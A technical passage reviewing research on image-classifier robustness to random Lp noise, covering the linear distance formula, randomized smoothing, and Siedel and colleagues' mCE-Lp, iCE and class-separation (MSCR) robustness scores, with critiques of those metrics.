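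Fawzi and colleagues tested the formula on four networks of the time, with 1,000 images each. At m = d/100, the measured length averaged 1.04 times the prediction for two ImageNet networks, 1.05 times for an MNIST network and 1.10 times for a CIFAR-10 network. The agreement was looser for single images, especially on MNIST, where the standard deviation was 0.34. They also restricted the perturbation to combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at random positions and sizes, and found an invisible pattern of these words that made a network classify an image as a pineapple.

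Fawzi and colleagues' proof for curved boundaries requires the radius of curvature to be at least 5d/m times the distance to the boundary. For a CIFAR image and fully random noise, that is more than 15,000 times the distance. This condition is sufficient but may not be necessary. They drew two-dimensional slices of three networks' decision boundaries, which looked almost straight except where the boundaries of different classes met. They did not measure the curvature that the proof restricts, which is hard to do in so many dimensions.

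Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured the curvature of decision boundaries directly on CIFAR-10 networks in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. They searched for the shortest change to an image that caused an error, then for the shortest one perpendicular to it, and so on up to 50 directions. The boundary curved noticeably more within these directions than within random ones. Treating the boundary as flat is therefore more accurate for random noise than for an attack.

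The 50 directions show that errors near an image are not isolated points, and they also rule out a flat boundary. If the boundary were flat, a change perpendicular to the shortest path to it would run parallel to it and never cross it. Even nine flat boundaries, one for each of the other classes in CIFAR-10, would allow at most nine of these directions. But for an ordinary network, Paiton and colleagues found that a change of length 0.25 caused an error for 98 of 100 images along the closest direction and for 89 along the tenth. Along the fiftieth, the changes needed to cause an error were still hard to see.

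### Networks compared with the linear formula

The linear formula might give the wrong distance to a network's nearest error if the real decision boundary is curved. Ford and colleagues tested this in 2019 on three CIFAR-10 networks and two ImageNet networks, including some trained on noise and one trained adversarially. For each test image, they found the σ at which Gaussian noise caused errors 1% of the time, then searched for the nearest error with PGD. For a linear classifier, that error would be 2.33σ away. The distances for most images were close to this value, so they concluded that adversarial examples are about as near as the error rates in noise suggest. The adversarially trained network deviated the most, with errors farther away than the formula predicted.

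The match is looser for individual images. For one ImageNet picture of a panda, the classifier labelled 0.1% of copies with noise of σ = 0.08 as "miniature poodle". The formula puts the nearest poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. When the attack could target any class, it found an error at 0.024, labelled "indri", a kind of lemur. The error rate for one wrong class is therefore a poor guide to how close errors in other classes are.

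### Errors near noisy images

A related theorem holds for every classifier, however curved its boundary. Suppose that Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ turns a clean image into an error with probability μ, where μ is below one half. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality then implies that

median distance from a noisy image to the nearest error ≤ −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ).

By the ordinary isoperimetric inequality, a disc has the shortest perimeter of all shapes with a given area. Here, the probability that a noisy image lands in the error set replaces area. Of all error sets with probability μ, a half-space (everything on one side of a plane) gains the least probability when it is extended by a given distance in every direction. The bound follows because a half-space extended by −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ) covers half the noisy images, so any other error set with probability μ covers at least half when extended by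 the same distance.

At σ = 0.1 and a 1% error rate, the bound is again 0.23. In the linear case, this was the distance from the clean image to the nearest error. Here it limits only the distance to an error from noisy images, which are about 5.54 away from the clean one. Suppose a classifier is right everywhere within 5.71 of a clean CIFAR image and wrong everywhere beyond. Noise with σ = 0.1 exceeds that distance about 1% of the time. The typical noisy image is then about 0.17 from an error, which is within the bound, but the clean image is 5.71 from one.

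Ford and colleagues also measured how close their five networks came to this bound. They made 1,000 noisy copies of each test image, ran PGD for 200 steps from each copy and took the median distance to an error. These medians were already close to the maximum that the theorem allows, and the true distances may be smaller because PGD can miss closer errors. Moving errors much further from noisy images would require networks like these to make fewer errors in noise. For example, at σ = 0.6, a median distance of more than 5 requires an error rate below 10⁻¹⁵.

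Other researchers have proved similar limits for simplified distributions of clean images, which could suggest that adversarial examples are unavoidable. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimated such limits from samples of real datasets and concluded that they are not the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable. More robust classifiers may therefore be possible.

### Turning noise accuracy into a guarantee

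Randomized smoothing uses random noise to build a classifier with a worst-case guarantee. Given any classifier f, the smoothed classifier g returns the class that f most often assigns to copies of the image with added Gaussian noise. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if f returns this class with probability at least q > 1/2, then g gives the same answer after any change with a Euclidean length below

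R = σ·Φ⁻¹(q).

To see why, suppose an adversary changes the image by δ, which moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. Among all classifiers that return the top class with probability q on the original cloud, the one whose probability drops the most is linear, with a boundary perpendicular to δ. Its probability falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − ‖δ‖₂/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ < R. Any other classifier in this group returns the top class at least as often, so that class keeps its majority. No larger radius can be guaranteed from q alone, because the linear classifier's majority answer changes just beyond R.

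With q = 99% and σ = 0.1, R is again 0.23. If f is linear, f and g are the same classifier, and R is its exact distance to the boundary when q is known exactly. If f is an ordinary network, the theorem's guarantee covers only g, not f used on its own. A change of length 0.01 may make f get an image wrong, but g is unaffected because it takes a vote over the whole cloud, where such errors are a small minority.

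The vote is also slow to compute. Since nobody can compute q exactly for a neural network, Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the top class and another 100,000 to find a lower limit for q, with at most a 0.1% chance of a false guarantee. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet picture. Even if f classifies all 100,000 copies the same way, the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ.

On 500 ImageNet test images, their best smoothed classifiers in 2019 achieved:

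| Guaranteed L2 radius | Correct with guarantee | Correct without an attack | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% | 1.00 |

Guaranteeing a larger radius requires stronger noise, which lowers accuracy. Cohen and colleagues had to train f on noisy images, since a network trained only on clean images may not recognise them under so much noise. At σ = 0.25, the noise added to an ImageNet image has an L2 norm of about 97, nearly 200 times the guaranteed radius of 0.5. This is the √d gap again, since the guarantee against worst-case noise relies on f classifying images under random noise that is larger by a factor on the order of √d.

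### Where the pattern breaks

An adversarially trained MNIST network shows that worst-case robustness and noise robustness can come apart. Ford and colleagues compared it with an ordinary network:

| Test images | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.3 | 96.9% | 78.2% |
| Pepper noise, level 0.2 | 81.4% | 27.5% |

The adversarially trained network withstands small L∞ changes better than the ordinary one, but it makes far more errors in random noise. It appears to have learned to apply a threshold to its input, treating each pixel as either black or white. A small change to a black pixel has no effect because it doesn't reach the threshold, even if the adversary coordinates it with changes to other pixels. Strong random noise pushes many pixels across the threshold. This behaviour is far from linear, so the formula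 no longer links the two kinds of robustness.

For networks that do follow the linear pattern, a high error rate in noise is a useful warning. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences that had seemed to resist attacks only because they made gradients useless to the attacker. None of these defences reduced errors in Gaussian noise, so a simple noise test could have exposed the problem.

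A low error rate in noise is much weaker evidence about adversarial robustness. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) argues that, in a broad class of problems, robustness to random noise typically coexists with vulnerability to attack and can hide it. Without an assumption about the shape of the decision boundary, noise tests on an ordinary network can't rule out this hidden vulnerability. For example, if a network misclassified a CIFAR image only inside a ball of radius 0.01 whose centre is 0.05 away, no feasible number of random draws would land in that ball, but an adversary would need a change of about 0.04.

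## Test sets with a fixed grid of norms and noise levels

The linear formula relates a network's errors to the length of the noise, but measuring the damage from random Lp noise requires testing many trained networks. Siedel and colleagues designed such a test around a fixed grid of norms and radii. They released the study in May 2023 and published it in computer vision conference proceedings in 2024.

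### Ninety kinds of noise

The grid has nine values of p with ten radii each, which makes 90 noise settings. The table gives the smallest and largest radius for each norm, along with the Euclidean lengths that follow from the length formula:

| Norm | CIFAR radii | Euclidean length | Tiny ImageNet radii | Euclidean length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 0.005 to 0.12 | 2.3 to 11.1 | 0.01 to 0.3 | 6.4 to 35.1 |
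| L0.5 | 25,000 to 400,000 | 0.40 to 6.4 | 200,000 to 12 million | 0.4 to 24.1 |
| L1 | 12.5 to 200 | 0.32 to 5.1 | 37.5 to 1,500 | 0.5 to 19.1 |
| L2 | 0.25 to 5 | 0.25 to 5.0 | 0.5 to 20 | 0.5 to 20.0 |
| L5 | 0.03 to 0.6 | 0.26 to 5.2 | 0.05 to 1.5 | 0.7 to 19.9 |
| L10 | 0.02 to 0.3 | 0.35 to 5.3 | 0.02 to 0.7 | 0.6 to 21.4 |
| L50 | 0.01 to 0.18 | 0.29 to 5.3 | 0.02 to 0.35 | 1.1 to 19.9 |
| L200 | 0.01 to 0.15 | 0.31 to 4.7 | 0.02 to 0.3 | 1.3 to 18.8 |
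| L∞ | 0.005 to 0.15 | 0.16 to 4.8 | 0.01 to 0.3 | 0.6 to 19.2 |

The L0 lengths are calculated for an image whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. None of the lengths account for clipping, which shortens the strongest L0.5 noise the most because that noise has the largest outliers.

Siedel and colleagues picked the norms and radii by hand to cover a wide range and to have each norm degrade an ordinary network clearly and by a similar amount. For the eight norms with p above zero, the strongest noise has almost the same Euclidean length, about 5 on CIFAR and about 20 on Tiny ImageNet, although the nominal radii differ by a factor of millions. This is a first sign that Euclidean length largely determines the damage. L0 is the exception, with its strongest noise about twice as long.

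Noise with an L2 norm of 5 changes a CIFAR pixel value by about 23 of the 255 brightness steps (root mean square), which is plainly visible. The strongest Tiny ImageNet noise is twice as strong per value. The radii are closer together at the lower end of each range. On CIFAR, for example, the fifth of the ten L2 radii is 1.5, less than a third of the largest.

The score for the whole grid is the mean corruption error for Lp noise, or mCE-Lp:

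mCE-Lp = (1/90) Σ E(p, s), summed over the nine norms p and the ten radii s,

where E(p, s) is the percentage of test images that the network gets wrong at that setting. Subtracting mCE-Lp from 100% gives the noise accuracy averaged over the grid. Each setting has equal weight, so L0 noise determines one ninth of the score.

### Training on one norm or on a mixture

Siedel and colleagues trained three kinds of convolutional network (WideResNet-28-4, DenseNet-201-12 and ResNeXt-29-32x4d) on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. All networks trained for 150 epochs with random flips and crops. Some also trained on noise drawn from the ball of a single norm, with one of two radii. Nearly all draws from such a ball lie at its surface, so each of these networks trained on noise of essentially one strength.

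Other networks trained on a mixture of noise settings, picked at random during training:

| Mixture | Norms | Radii | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | All nine | All ten | 90 |
| C2 | L0, L2 and L∞ | All ten | 30 |
| C3 | All nine | The five smallest | 45 |

To save time, the team drew the noise once for every eight training images, which added almost nothing to the cost of training.

C1 contains exactly the 90 settings of the test grid, so a network trained on C1 is tested on new images and new random draws, but not on any new kind or strength of noise. The same is true of C2 for a third of the grid and of C3 for half of it. The mCE-Lp values of networks trained on these sets show how well training on known noise works, but they show little about robustness to noise that the developer did not foresee.

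### Errors over the grid

These are the results for DenseNet on CIFAR-100, in percent, with the stronger of the two radii for each single norm:

| Training noise | Clean error | mCE-Lp |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.21 | 53.70 |
| L0, ε = 0.03 | 23.62 | 47.25 |
| L0.5, ε = 150,000 | 26.35 | 33.83 |
| L1, ε = 100 | 29.12 | 34.12 |
| L2, ε = 2.5 | 28.98 | 35.11 |
| L50, ε = 0.08 | 28.95 | 36.39 |
| L∞, ε = 0.04 | 28.89 | 37.41 |
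| C1 | 27.51 | 29.67 |
| C2 | 26.04 | 28.38 |
| C3 | 24.60 | 29.88 |

The ordinary network misclassifies more than half of the noisy images, 30 percentage points more than without noise. Training on a single norm above L0 lowers mCE-Lp to between 34% and 37% but raises the clean error by 3 to 6 points. C2 does better on the grid and raises the clean error by 2.8 points. Its average error under noise is only 2.3 points above its clean error. C3 is trained without the larger half of the radii, yet its error on the grid is only 1.5 points higher than C2's, and it raises the clean error by half as much.

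The pattern holds across architectures. Averaged over all three architectures and both CIFAR datasets, C2 lowers mCE-Lp by 27.9 points and raises clean error by 1.8. On Tiny ImageNet, C2 lowers mCE-Lp by 15.5 points and raises clean error by 0.4, while C3 lowers clean error by 0.14 points.

Siedel and colleagues conclude that training on combinations of noise works better than training on a single kind. This is true of the networks they trained, but their mixtures also contain many noise strengths, where single-norm training has one, and include L0 noise, which is also in the test. The team cites an earlier finding that networks trained on one type of noise overfit to both its type and its level. Training a network on L2 noise at all ten radii would show how much of the gain comes from varying the strength and how much from varying the norm.

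The published mCE-Lp values for TrivialAugment on Tiny ImageNet look wrong. This training method applies a random edit, such as a rotation or a colour change, to each training image. Its scores for the three architectures are 72.36, 77.88 and 74.95, while other augmentation methods score between 48 and 54. The three scores nearly match the error rates under realistic damage in the neighbouring column, which are 72.39, 77.92 and 74.98. A copying error is the likely cause, so the three values are best ignored.

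### Noise that people can barely see

The second score covers only the six settings that the team judged imperceptible, with Euclidean lengths of 0.3 to 0.6 on CIFAR. The imperceptible corruption error, or iCE, is the average relative increase in error:

iCE = (1/6) Σ (Eᵢ − E_clean) / E_clean, with i running over the six settings.

For the ordinary DenseNet on CIFAR-100, clean error is 23.21% and iCE is 12.4%, so the average error under barely visible noise is 23.21% × 1.124 ≈ 26.1%. That is about 290 more errors in a test set of 10,000 images. The team regards a low iCE as a minimum requirement for a robust classifier.

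Because iCE is relative, it can be misleading when clean error rates differ:

| Dataset (ordinary DenseNet) | Clean error | iCE | Error under barely visible noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.4% | 17.2% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.2% | 12.4% | 26.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 37.4% | 1.4% | 37.9% |

CIFAR-10 has the highest iCE, but the noise adds three times as many errors on CIFAR-100. On Tiny ImageNet, the noise adds only half a percentage point to the error rate, even though five of the six settings are stronger per pixel value than the corresponding CIFAR settings. The vulnerability to invisible noise that the study reports therefore applies mainly to the two CIFAR datasets.

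Popular augmentation methods don't remove this vulnerability by themselves. Siedel and colleagues tested TrivialAugment, RandAugment (which applies several random edits to an image), AugMix (which blends several edited versions of an image) and Mixup (which blends two images and their labels). Without noise in training, iCE on the CIFAR datasets ranged from 3.6% to 19.0%, depending on the method and architecture. They call these networks "still equally vulnerable", which is too strong for AugMix, because it cut the iCE of DenseNet on CIFAR-10 from 17.2% to 4.6%, although a ResNeXt with AugMix still had 9.2%.

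Noise training brings iCE close to zero for every norm except L0, and the team concludes that it solves the problem. Converting iCE back into error rates gives a less favourable picture. For DenseNet on CIFAR-10:

| Augmentation | iCE alone | iCE with C2 | Error under barely visible noise, alone | The same, with C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 14.7% | 3.5% | 5.3% | 5.5% |
| AugMix | 4.6% | 2.1% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
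| TrivialAugment | 8.4% | 2.3% | 4.8% | 5.1% |

Adding C2 lowers iCE in all three cases, but the networks make slightly more mistakes on barely noisy images because their error on clean images rises by more than the additional error from noise falls. On CIFAR-100, the same happens with AugMix and TrivialAugment, while the error rate with Mixup falls slightly, from 23.9% to 23.5%. Without any of these methods, the CIFAR-100 DenseNet trained on C2 has an error rate of 26.3% under barely visible noise, compared with 26.1% for the ordinary network. Training on strong L1 noise raises the error rate further, to 29.1%, although the iCE is −0.1%.

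Training with gentler noise does help. When trained with L2 noise of radius 1, the same network misclassifies 24.8% of images with or without barely visible noise, 1.3 points fewer than the ordinary network. C3 also reaches 24.8%. Testing whether a network copes with invisible noise therefore requires looking at the error rate as well as iCE.

Several noise-trained networks have a slightly negative iCE, meaning that they make fewer errors on faintly noisy images than on clean ones. This may be because nearly all their training images carried noise at the full radius, which would make clean images slightly different from what they were trained on. The difference in error is at most 1.0% of the clean error, or about 26 images in 10,000.

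### Does robustness to one norm carry over to others?

Siedel and colleagues expected each network to do best against the norm it had trained on, partly because the volumes of the norm balls differ so much. To check, they normalised the accuracies at each test setting so that the best noise-trained network scored 100%, and averaged the results over radii, architectures and datasets to get one number for each pair of training norm and test norm.

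The expectation held only for L0. Networks trained on L0 noise were very robust to it but did worse than the others on everything else, and no other training norm gave good protection against L0 noise. Training on any norm above zero helped against all norms above zero. Of these norms, those with low values of p worked best overall. Networks trained on L0.5 or L1 noise even withstood L∞ noise better than networks trained on L∞ noise.

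That last result is weaker evidence for low p than it seems, because the training noises differed in strength. Their Euclidean lengths, computed from the formula, go a long way towards explaining the mCE-Lp values of DenseNet on CIFAR-100:

| Training norm | Length at the weaker radius | mCE-Lp | Length at the stronger radius | mCE-Lp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0.5 | 1.2 | 41.2% | 2.4 | 33.8% |
| L1 | 1.3 | 41.9% | 2.6 | 34.1% |
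| L2 | 1.0 | 44.1% | 2.5 | 35.1% |
| L50 | 0.9 | 44.9% | 2.3 | 36.4% |
| L∞ | 0.6 | 43.8% | 1.3 | 37.4% |

At the smaller radii, the two norms with low p had the longest noise vectors and the best scores. The L∞ noise vectors were the shortest at both noise levels, so a network trained on them had less exposure to strong noise of any kind.

The L∞ scores are still better than such short noise should produce, and the clean error at the larger L∞ radius matches that of L2 noise twice as long. The L∞ row would fit the pattern if the training code moved every value by exactly +ε or −ε instead of by a uniform random amount, because the noise lengths would then be 1.1 and 2.2. This is a guess, since the paper describes uniform draws.

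Averages over the three architectures do not favour low p either. On CIFAR, at the weaker radii, mCE-Lp fell by 11.9 points with L2 training, 10.9 with L∞ and 10.6 with L0.5. On Tiny ImageNet, the reduction increased with noise length, from 3.0 points for L2 noise of length 2.0 to 4.4 for L0.5 noise of length 2.4 and 4.5 for L∞ noise of length 2.6. The one advantage of L0.5 there is that clean error fell by 0.1 points, while with L∞ it rose by 0.8.

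### Overlap or equal length

Siedel and colleagues use the overlap in their simulation to explain why robustness transfers between norms. In their account, training on one type of noise also improves robustness to other types that come from the same region of image space. L0 draws almost never fall in the same region as L2 draws, which would explain why L0 is an exception.

The explanation has two weaknesses. First, even when one ball lies inside another, the two can produce noise of different strengths, so training on one may not include noise like the other's. Second, L∞ and L2 were fairly distinct in the simulation, yet training on other norms protected networks well against L∞ noise, a mismatch the team notes.

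A simpler explanation is that a network's errors depend mainly on the Euclidean length of the noise. When a classifier uses many pixels, the failure rate in the linear formula depends on the noise length L and the distance D to the boundary, but not on p. A network trained to withstand L2 noise of length 2.5 should then also withstand L1 or L∞ noise of the same Euclidean length. This would explain the matching maximum lengths in the grid and most of the training results.

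The length of the training noise alone can't explain the L0 result. L0 noise with ε = 0.03 has a length of about 5.5, more than twice that of the strong L2 noise, but the network trained on it scores 47.3% on the grid, compared with 35.1% for the network trained on the strong L2 noise. L0 noise leaves most pixel values untouched and sets the rest to black or white. A network could learn to ignore these isolated extremes and rely on the intact values around them, which would not help when noise changes every value slightly. This explanation requires no assumption about the volumes of balls, but the study does not test it.

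A matched comparison could separate the two explanations for the norms above zero. Take a CIFAR network trained on L2 noise of radius 2.5 and test it on two noises of equal length:

- L2 noise with ε = 3.84, whose ball contains the whole training ball.
- L∞ noise with ε = 0.12, which also has a length of 3.84. Between radii of about 0.08 and 0.17, neither the L∞ ball nor the training ball contains draws from the other.

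If length determines the error rates, they should be about the same, whereas if overlap does, the network should do clearly worse on the L∞ noise. Each published score averages over ten radii, so we can't use the scores to tell which explanation is right.

### How much of the grid is needed

Under either explanation, most of the grid is repetitive, as Siedel and colleagues acknowledge. Eight of the nine norms are above zero, and their 80 settings, out of 90 in total, test much the same thing. The L0 norm tests something different but has a weight of only one ninth in mCE-Lp, so a network could fail badly on it without much effect on the score. Separate scores for L0 and one other norm would be more informative and need only 20 settings.

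The training results are consistent with this. C2, which contains only one norm strictly between 0 and ∞, matched or slightly beat C1 on the grid, even though C1 included every test setting. The team suggests that C2 might improve further with less L∞ noise, or with L0.5, L1 or plain Gaussian noise in place of L2.

Small differences between networks could be due to chance. The study does not report the spread over repeated training runs, and its discussion calls for such runs to account for chance. C2 leads C1 by an average of 0.4 points on the CIFAR datasets. For iCE on CIFAR-10, a difference of one percentage point is about five images in 10,000. The gaps between ordinary and noise-trained networks on the grid, which are 12 to 28 points for the mixtures, are far too large to be due to chance.

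The radii matter more than the number of norms because they determine how strongly the average favours noise training. On CIFAR-100, C2 has no advantage over ordinary training under barely visible noise, but leads by 25 points over the full grid. Adding stronger noise settings could change that lead again. Siedel and colleagues chose both ends of the scale by judgement, using the appearance of a few images for iCE and the errors of an ordinary network for mCE-Lp.

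## Setting the noise level from the distance between classes

A year before the grid study, the same research group tried to derive the radius ε from the dataset instead of choosing it by eye. In *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022) set ε to half the smallest distance between two images of different classes.

The team's motive was machinery safety. European law requires a risk assessment for machinery, and risk combines the probability of a hazardous event with its severity. If a classifier's mistake could injure someone, the assessment needs an estimate of how often the classifier fails. The team regarded deliberate attacks as mainly a security problem and studied only random noise.

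### The room between classes

The class separation distance of a dataset is the smallest distance between any two images with different labels. Half of it gives the test radius:

ε_min = ½ · min ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ₚ, over all pairs of images with yᵢ ≠ yⱼ.

For CIFAR-10 and p = ∞, the separation distance is 54/255, or 0.212. Any two CIFAR-10 images with different labels therefore differ by at least 54 brightness steps in at least one of their 3,072 values. The test radius is half that distance, 27/255 or 0.106, which is about ten times the L∞ radius that the group later judged imperceptible. Balls of this radius around two images of different classes can touch but not overlap.

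The argument for this radius comes from Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. They were responding to claims that robust classifiers must be less accurate, which would be true if the classes overlapped or nearly did. They measured the L∞ separation of four training sets:

| Dataset | Smallest separation | Half of it | Usual attack radius |
|---|---|---|---|
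| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.369 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.106 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet (nine classes) | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.005 |

In each case, half the separation exceeds the radius usually allowed in attacks. Yang and colleagues prove that a classifier can then be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Their classifier picks the class whose nearest member is closest to the input. An unchanged CIFAR-10 image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 54 steps from every other class. By the triangle inequality, changing each value by fewer than 27 steps alters each of these distances by less than 27. The image is then still less than 27 steps from its own class and more than 27 from every other, so the classifier's answer stays the same.

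### What separation leaves open

Building this classifier requires every image that could ever belong to each class. With a finite collection, the proof covers only the images in it, and new ones may lie closer to the wrong class. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that such images must be rare because none appear in the test sets.

Separation also does not show that a network can learn the classes. When Yang and colleagues shuffled the CIFAR-10 labels at random, the smallest separation in the training set fell only from 0.212 to 0.125. Half of that is still twice the usual attack radius, so by the theorem a perfectly robust classifier exists even for these meaningless labels. The average distance from an image to the nearest one with a different label barely changed, from 0.479 to 0.476. The measurement mostly reflects how far apart CIFAR-10 images are in general, and much less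 how far apart the classes are.

To show that ordinary networks can represent such a classifier, the team trained some with the test images included. On CIFAR-10, this gave 100% clean accuracy and 99.99% accuracy under a PGD attack at a radius of 0.031. The result shows that the network is large enough to fit those images, but not that training could have produced the same solution without them. The attack radius was also less than a third of ε_min.

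Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, proved that a network with roughly N·d parameters can withstand every small change to N well-separated training images with d values each. Withstanding worst-case changes to unseen images, however, can require a number of parameters that grows exponentially with d, even if a flat boundary separates the two classes. If the images vary in only k underlying ways, the required size grows exponentially with k instead. These results concern the hardest datasets that satisfy the assumptions, so they don't establish how large a network CIFAR-10 needs. More recently, *The Cost of Robustness* (2025) also measured robustness relative to class separation, expressing its radius as a fraction of half the L2 distance between classes.

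Random noise is a much easier case. Wang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on random L∞ noise of about 25/255, close to ε_min. It correctly classified 95.6% of noisy training images and 89.9% of noisy test images, a gap of about 6 points, which is similar to that of ordinary networks on clean images. They also proved that the gap between training and test loss under random noise has a bound that grows only logarithmically with the network's width.

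### Computing the score

Siedel and colleagues call their score minimal separation corruption robustness (MSCR). Computing it takes five steps:

1. Find the closest pair of images with different labels and halve their distance to get ε_min.
2. Train the classifier and measure its clean accuracy.
3. Draw k random points uniformly from the ball of radius ε_min around each test image, and measure the accuracy on them.
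4. Compute MSCR = (noise accuracy − clean accuracy) / clean accuracy.
5. Repeat from step 2 with new random choices, and average the scores.

A negative MSCR means that noise causes more errors than it corrects, zero means that the two balance, and a positive score means that the classifier is more accurate on noisy images than on clean ones. Siedel and colleagues interpret a negative score as an avoidable loss of accuracy, since a classifier that kept the classes apart would not have this loss.

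Dividing by clean accuracy is meant to isolate robustness, but it also hides how accurate the classifier is. A network that labels every image "cat" would have an MSCR of zero, which seems ideal.

### Results in two dimensions and on CIFAR-10

The first experiment used 4,674 points in a square, divided into two classes. The dataset came from *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), which also uses class separation in arguments about safety. The dataset's separation distance in L∞ is 0.008, so ε_min is half of that, 0.004. The team trained random forests, each with 100 decision trees that vote on the class, with several levels of L∞ noise. They drew ten noisy copies of each test point and averaged the results over 1,200 runs.

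Without noise training, the forests had a clean accuracy of 99.53% and an MSCR of −0.126%. Training noise of 0.007 raised clean accuracy to 99.78%, which cut the error rate by more than half, and improved MSCR to −0.055%. MSCR was highest, at +0.090%, with the strongest training noise, 0.03. Choosing a classifier by MSCR alone would therefore have selected these forests, even though they had the lowest accuracy on both clean data (97.35%) and the noise used for MSCR.

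A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each point the label of the closest training point, had better clean accuracy and MSCR than the forests at every training noise level up to 0.007. Training it with noise in this range made no difference. Its boundary already runs halfway between neighbouring points of different classes, which is where noise training tends to move a forest's boundary.

For CIFAR-10, the team trained a wide residual network (WideResNet-28-10) 20 times at each noise level and drew one noisy copy of each test image:

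| Training noise (L∞) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at ε = 0.106 | MSCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7% | 59.3% | −35.4% |
| 0.02 | 91.9% | 67.5% | −26.5% |
| 0.03 | 91.3% | 74.1% | −18.8% |
| 0.05 | 90.4% | 83.8% | −7.3% |
| 0.07 | 88.6% | 88.3% | −0.4% |
| 0.106 | 86.1% | 88.2% | +2.5% |
| 0.15 | 82.0% | 84.2% | +2.7% |

The ordinary network loses about a third of its accuracy under this noise. Training with noise of 0.07 removes nearly all of this loss but lowers clean accuracy by 3 points. The results are similar to those of Wang and colleagues, whose ordinary network with this architecture was 57.6% accurate at a noise level of about 25/255.

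MSCR again gives the highest score to the wrong network, the one trained at 0.15. The network trained at 0.07 is 4 points more accurate on the same noisy images and almost 7 points more accurate on clean ones.

The scores also can't be compared between datasets. The CIFAR-10 radius is 26 times that of the two-dimensional dataset, and the Euclidean length of the noise is about 1,000 times as great. So an MSCR of −35% on one and −0.1% on the other does not mean that the forest is a more robust kind of classifier.

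### Why noise can raise accuracy

Siedel and colleagues attribute positive scores to the decision boundary, which tends to lie closer to misclassified images than to correctly classified ones. Noise is therefore more likely to correct a wrong classification than to make a correct one wrong.

Another possible explanation is that noise-trained networks are almost never trained on clean images, as suggested for the negative iCE values in the grid study. The accuracies fit this explanation, since every network with training noise of 0.03 or more was most accurate at the noise level it was trained on. The network trained at 0.15 was 82.0% accurate on clean images and 85.4% at ε = 0.15. Wang and colleagues' network trained at about 25/255 also scored 2 points higher on noisy images than on clean ones. A positive MSCR may therefore show only that the training noise was strong.

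### Matching the training noise to the test noise

Each of these networks was most accurate at the noise level it was trained on, but a network trained at a different level was often more accurate there. In two dimensions, training noise of 0.007 gave the best accuracy for every test noise from zero to 0.007. For test noise of 0.015 and above, the best forests were trained on noise weaker than the test noise. At a test noise of ε = 0.03, for example, training noise of 0.02 worked best. Strong training noise may reduce accuracy here because it moves points into the other class's area without changing their labels.

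On CIFAR-10, the matching network was the most accurate at only two of the eight test levels, but most of the differences were too small to be reliable. At ε = 0.106, the network trained at ε = 0.07 led the matching network by 0.07 percentage points, while the 95% confidence intervals were about ±0.4 points. The lead was sizeable only at ε = 0.15, where the network trained at ε = 0.106 reached 86.1% accuracy and the matching network reached 85.4%. A developer who expects a certain noise level therefore loses little accuracy by training at that level, and may do slightly better by training with weaker noise if the expected noise is strong.

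### Does robustness to noise cost accuracy?

Siedel and colleagues also tested whether a classifier can gain robustness without losing clean accuracy. The forests clearly did. On CIFAR-10, training noise of 0.01 raised clean accuracy from 91.68% to 91.93%, about 25 more correct images out of 10,000. This gain was not statistically significant over 20 runs, and the team presents it only as suggestive.

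The gain did not reappear in the later grid study by Siedel and colleagues, where L∞ training noise of 0.02 raised clean error by 1.5 points on average over three architectures and both CIFAR datasets. Weak noise therefore lowers accuracy on such images by somewhere between nothing and a point or two, far less than adversarial training does. Strong training noise of 0.15 lowered clean accuracy by almost 10 points in the 2022 experiment. The separation between classes shows that a perfect classifier could avoid this loss, but the networks in these experiments did not.

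### Is half the separation a special radius?

Siedel and colleagues tested for a collapse in accuracy above ε_min, which might occur if ε_min marked the limit of what a classifier can withstand, and found none. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network was 89% accurate at ε = 0.03, 77% at 0.07, 59% at 0.106 and 37% at 0.15. ε_min also did not predict the training noise level that gave the best clean accuracy. That level was nearly twice ε_min in two dimensions and about a tenth of it on CIFAR-10.

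In high dimensions, there is little reason to expect random noise just above ε_min to make a loss of accuracy unavoidable. Two balls start to overlap when their radius exceeds half the distance between their centres, but random draws almost never land in the overlap. Suppose that two grey images differ by only five brightness steps in each of their 3,072 values. At ε = 0.15, their L∞ balls overlap heavily along every axis, yet the shared region is only about one part in 10^90 of either ball, so a classifier could still tell the noisy copies apart. The CIFAR-10 network trained at 0.106 had the same accuracy, 86.1%, on clean images and at ε = 0.15, so noise well beyond ε_min need not reduce accuracy. For worst-case changes, ε_min is, if anything, too large, because an adversary can sometimes make a CIFAR-10 image unrecognisable within 8/255.

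The radius also depends on a single pair of images. In the SVHN training set, one image appears twice, labelled once as a 1 and once as a 5. The separation distance is therefore zero, which would make MSCR zero for every classifier. Yang and colleagues had to remove three of the 73,257 images to obtain the 0.094 in their table, and they also removed duplicates with conflicting labels from Restricted ImageNet. Even in a clean dataset, adding images can shrink the smallest distance but never increase it, so a larger dataset of similar images tends to produce an easier test.

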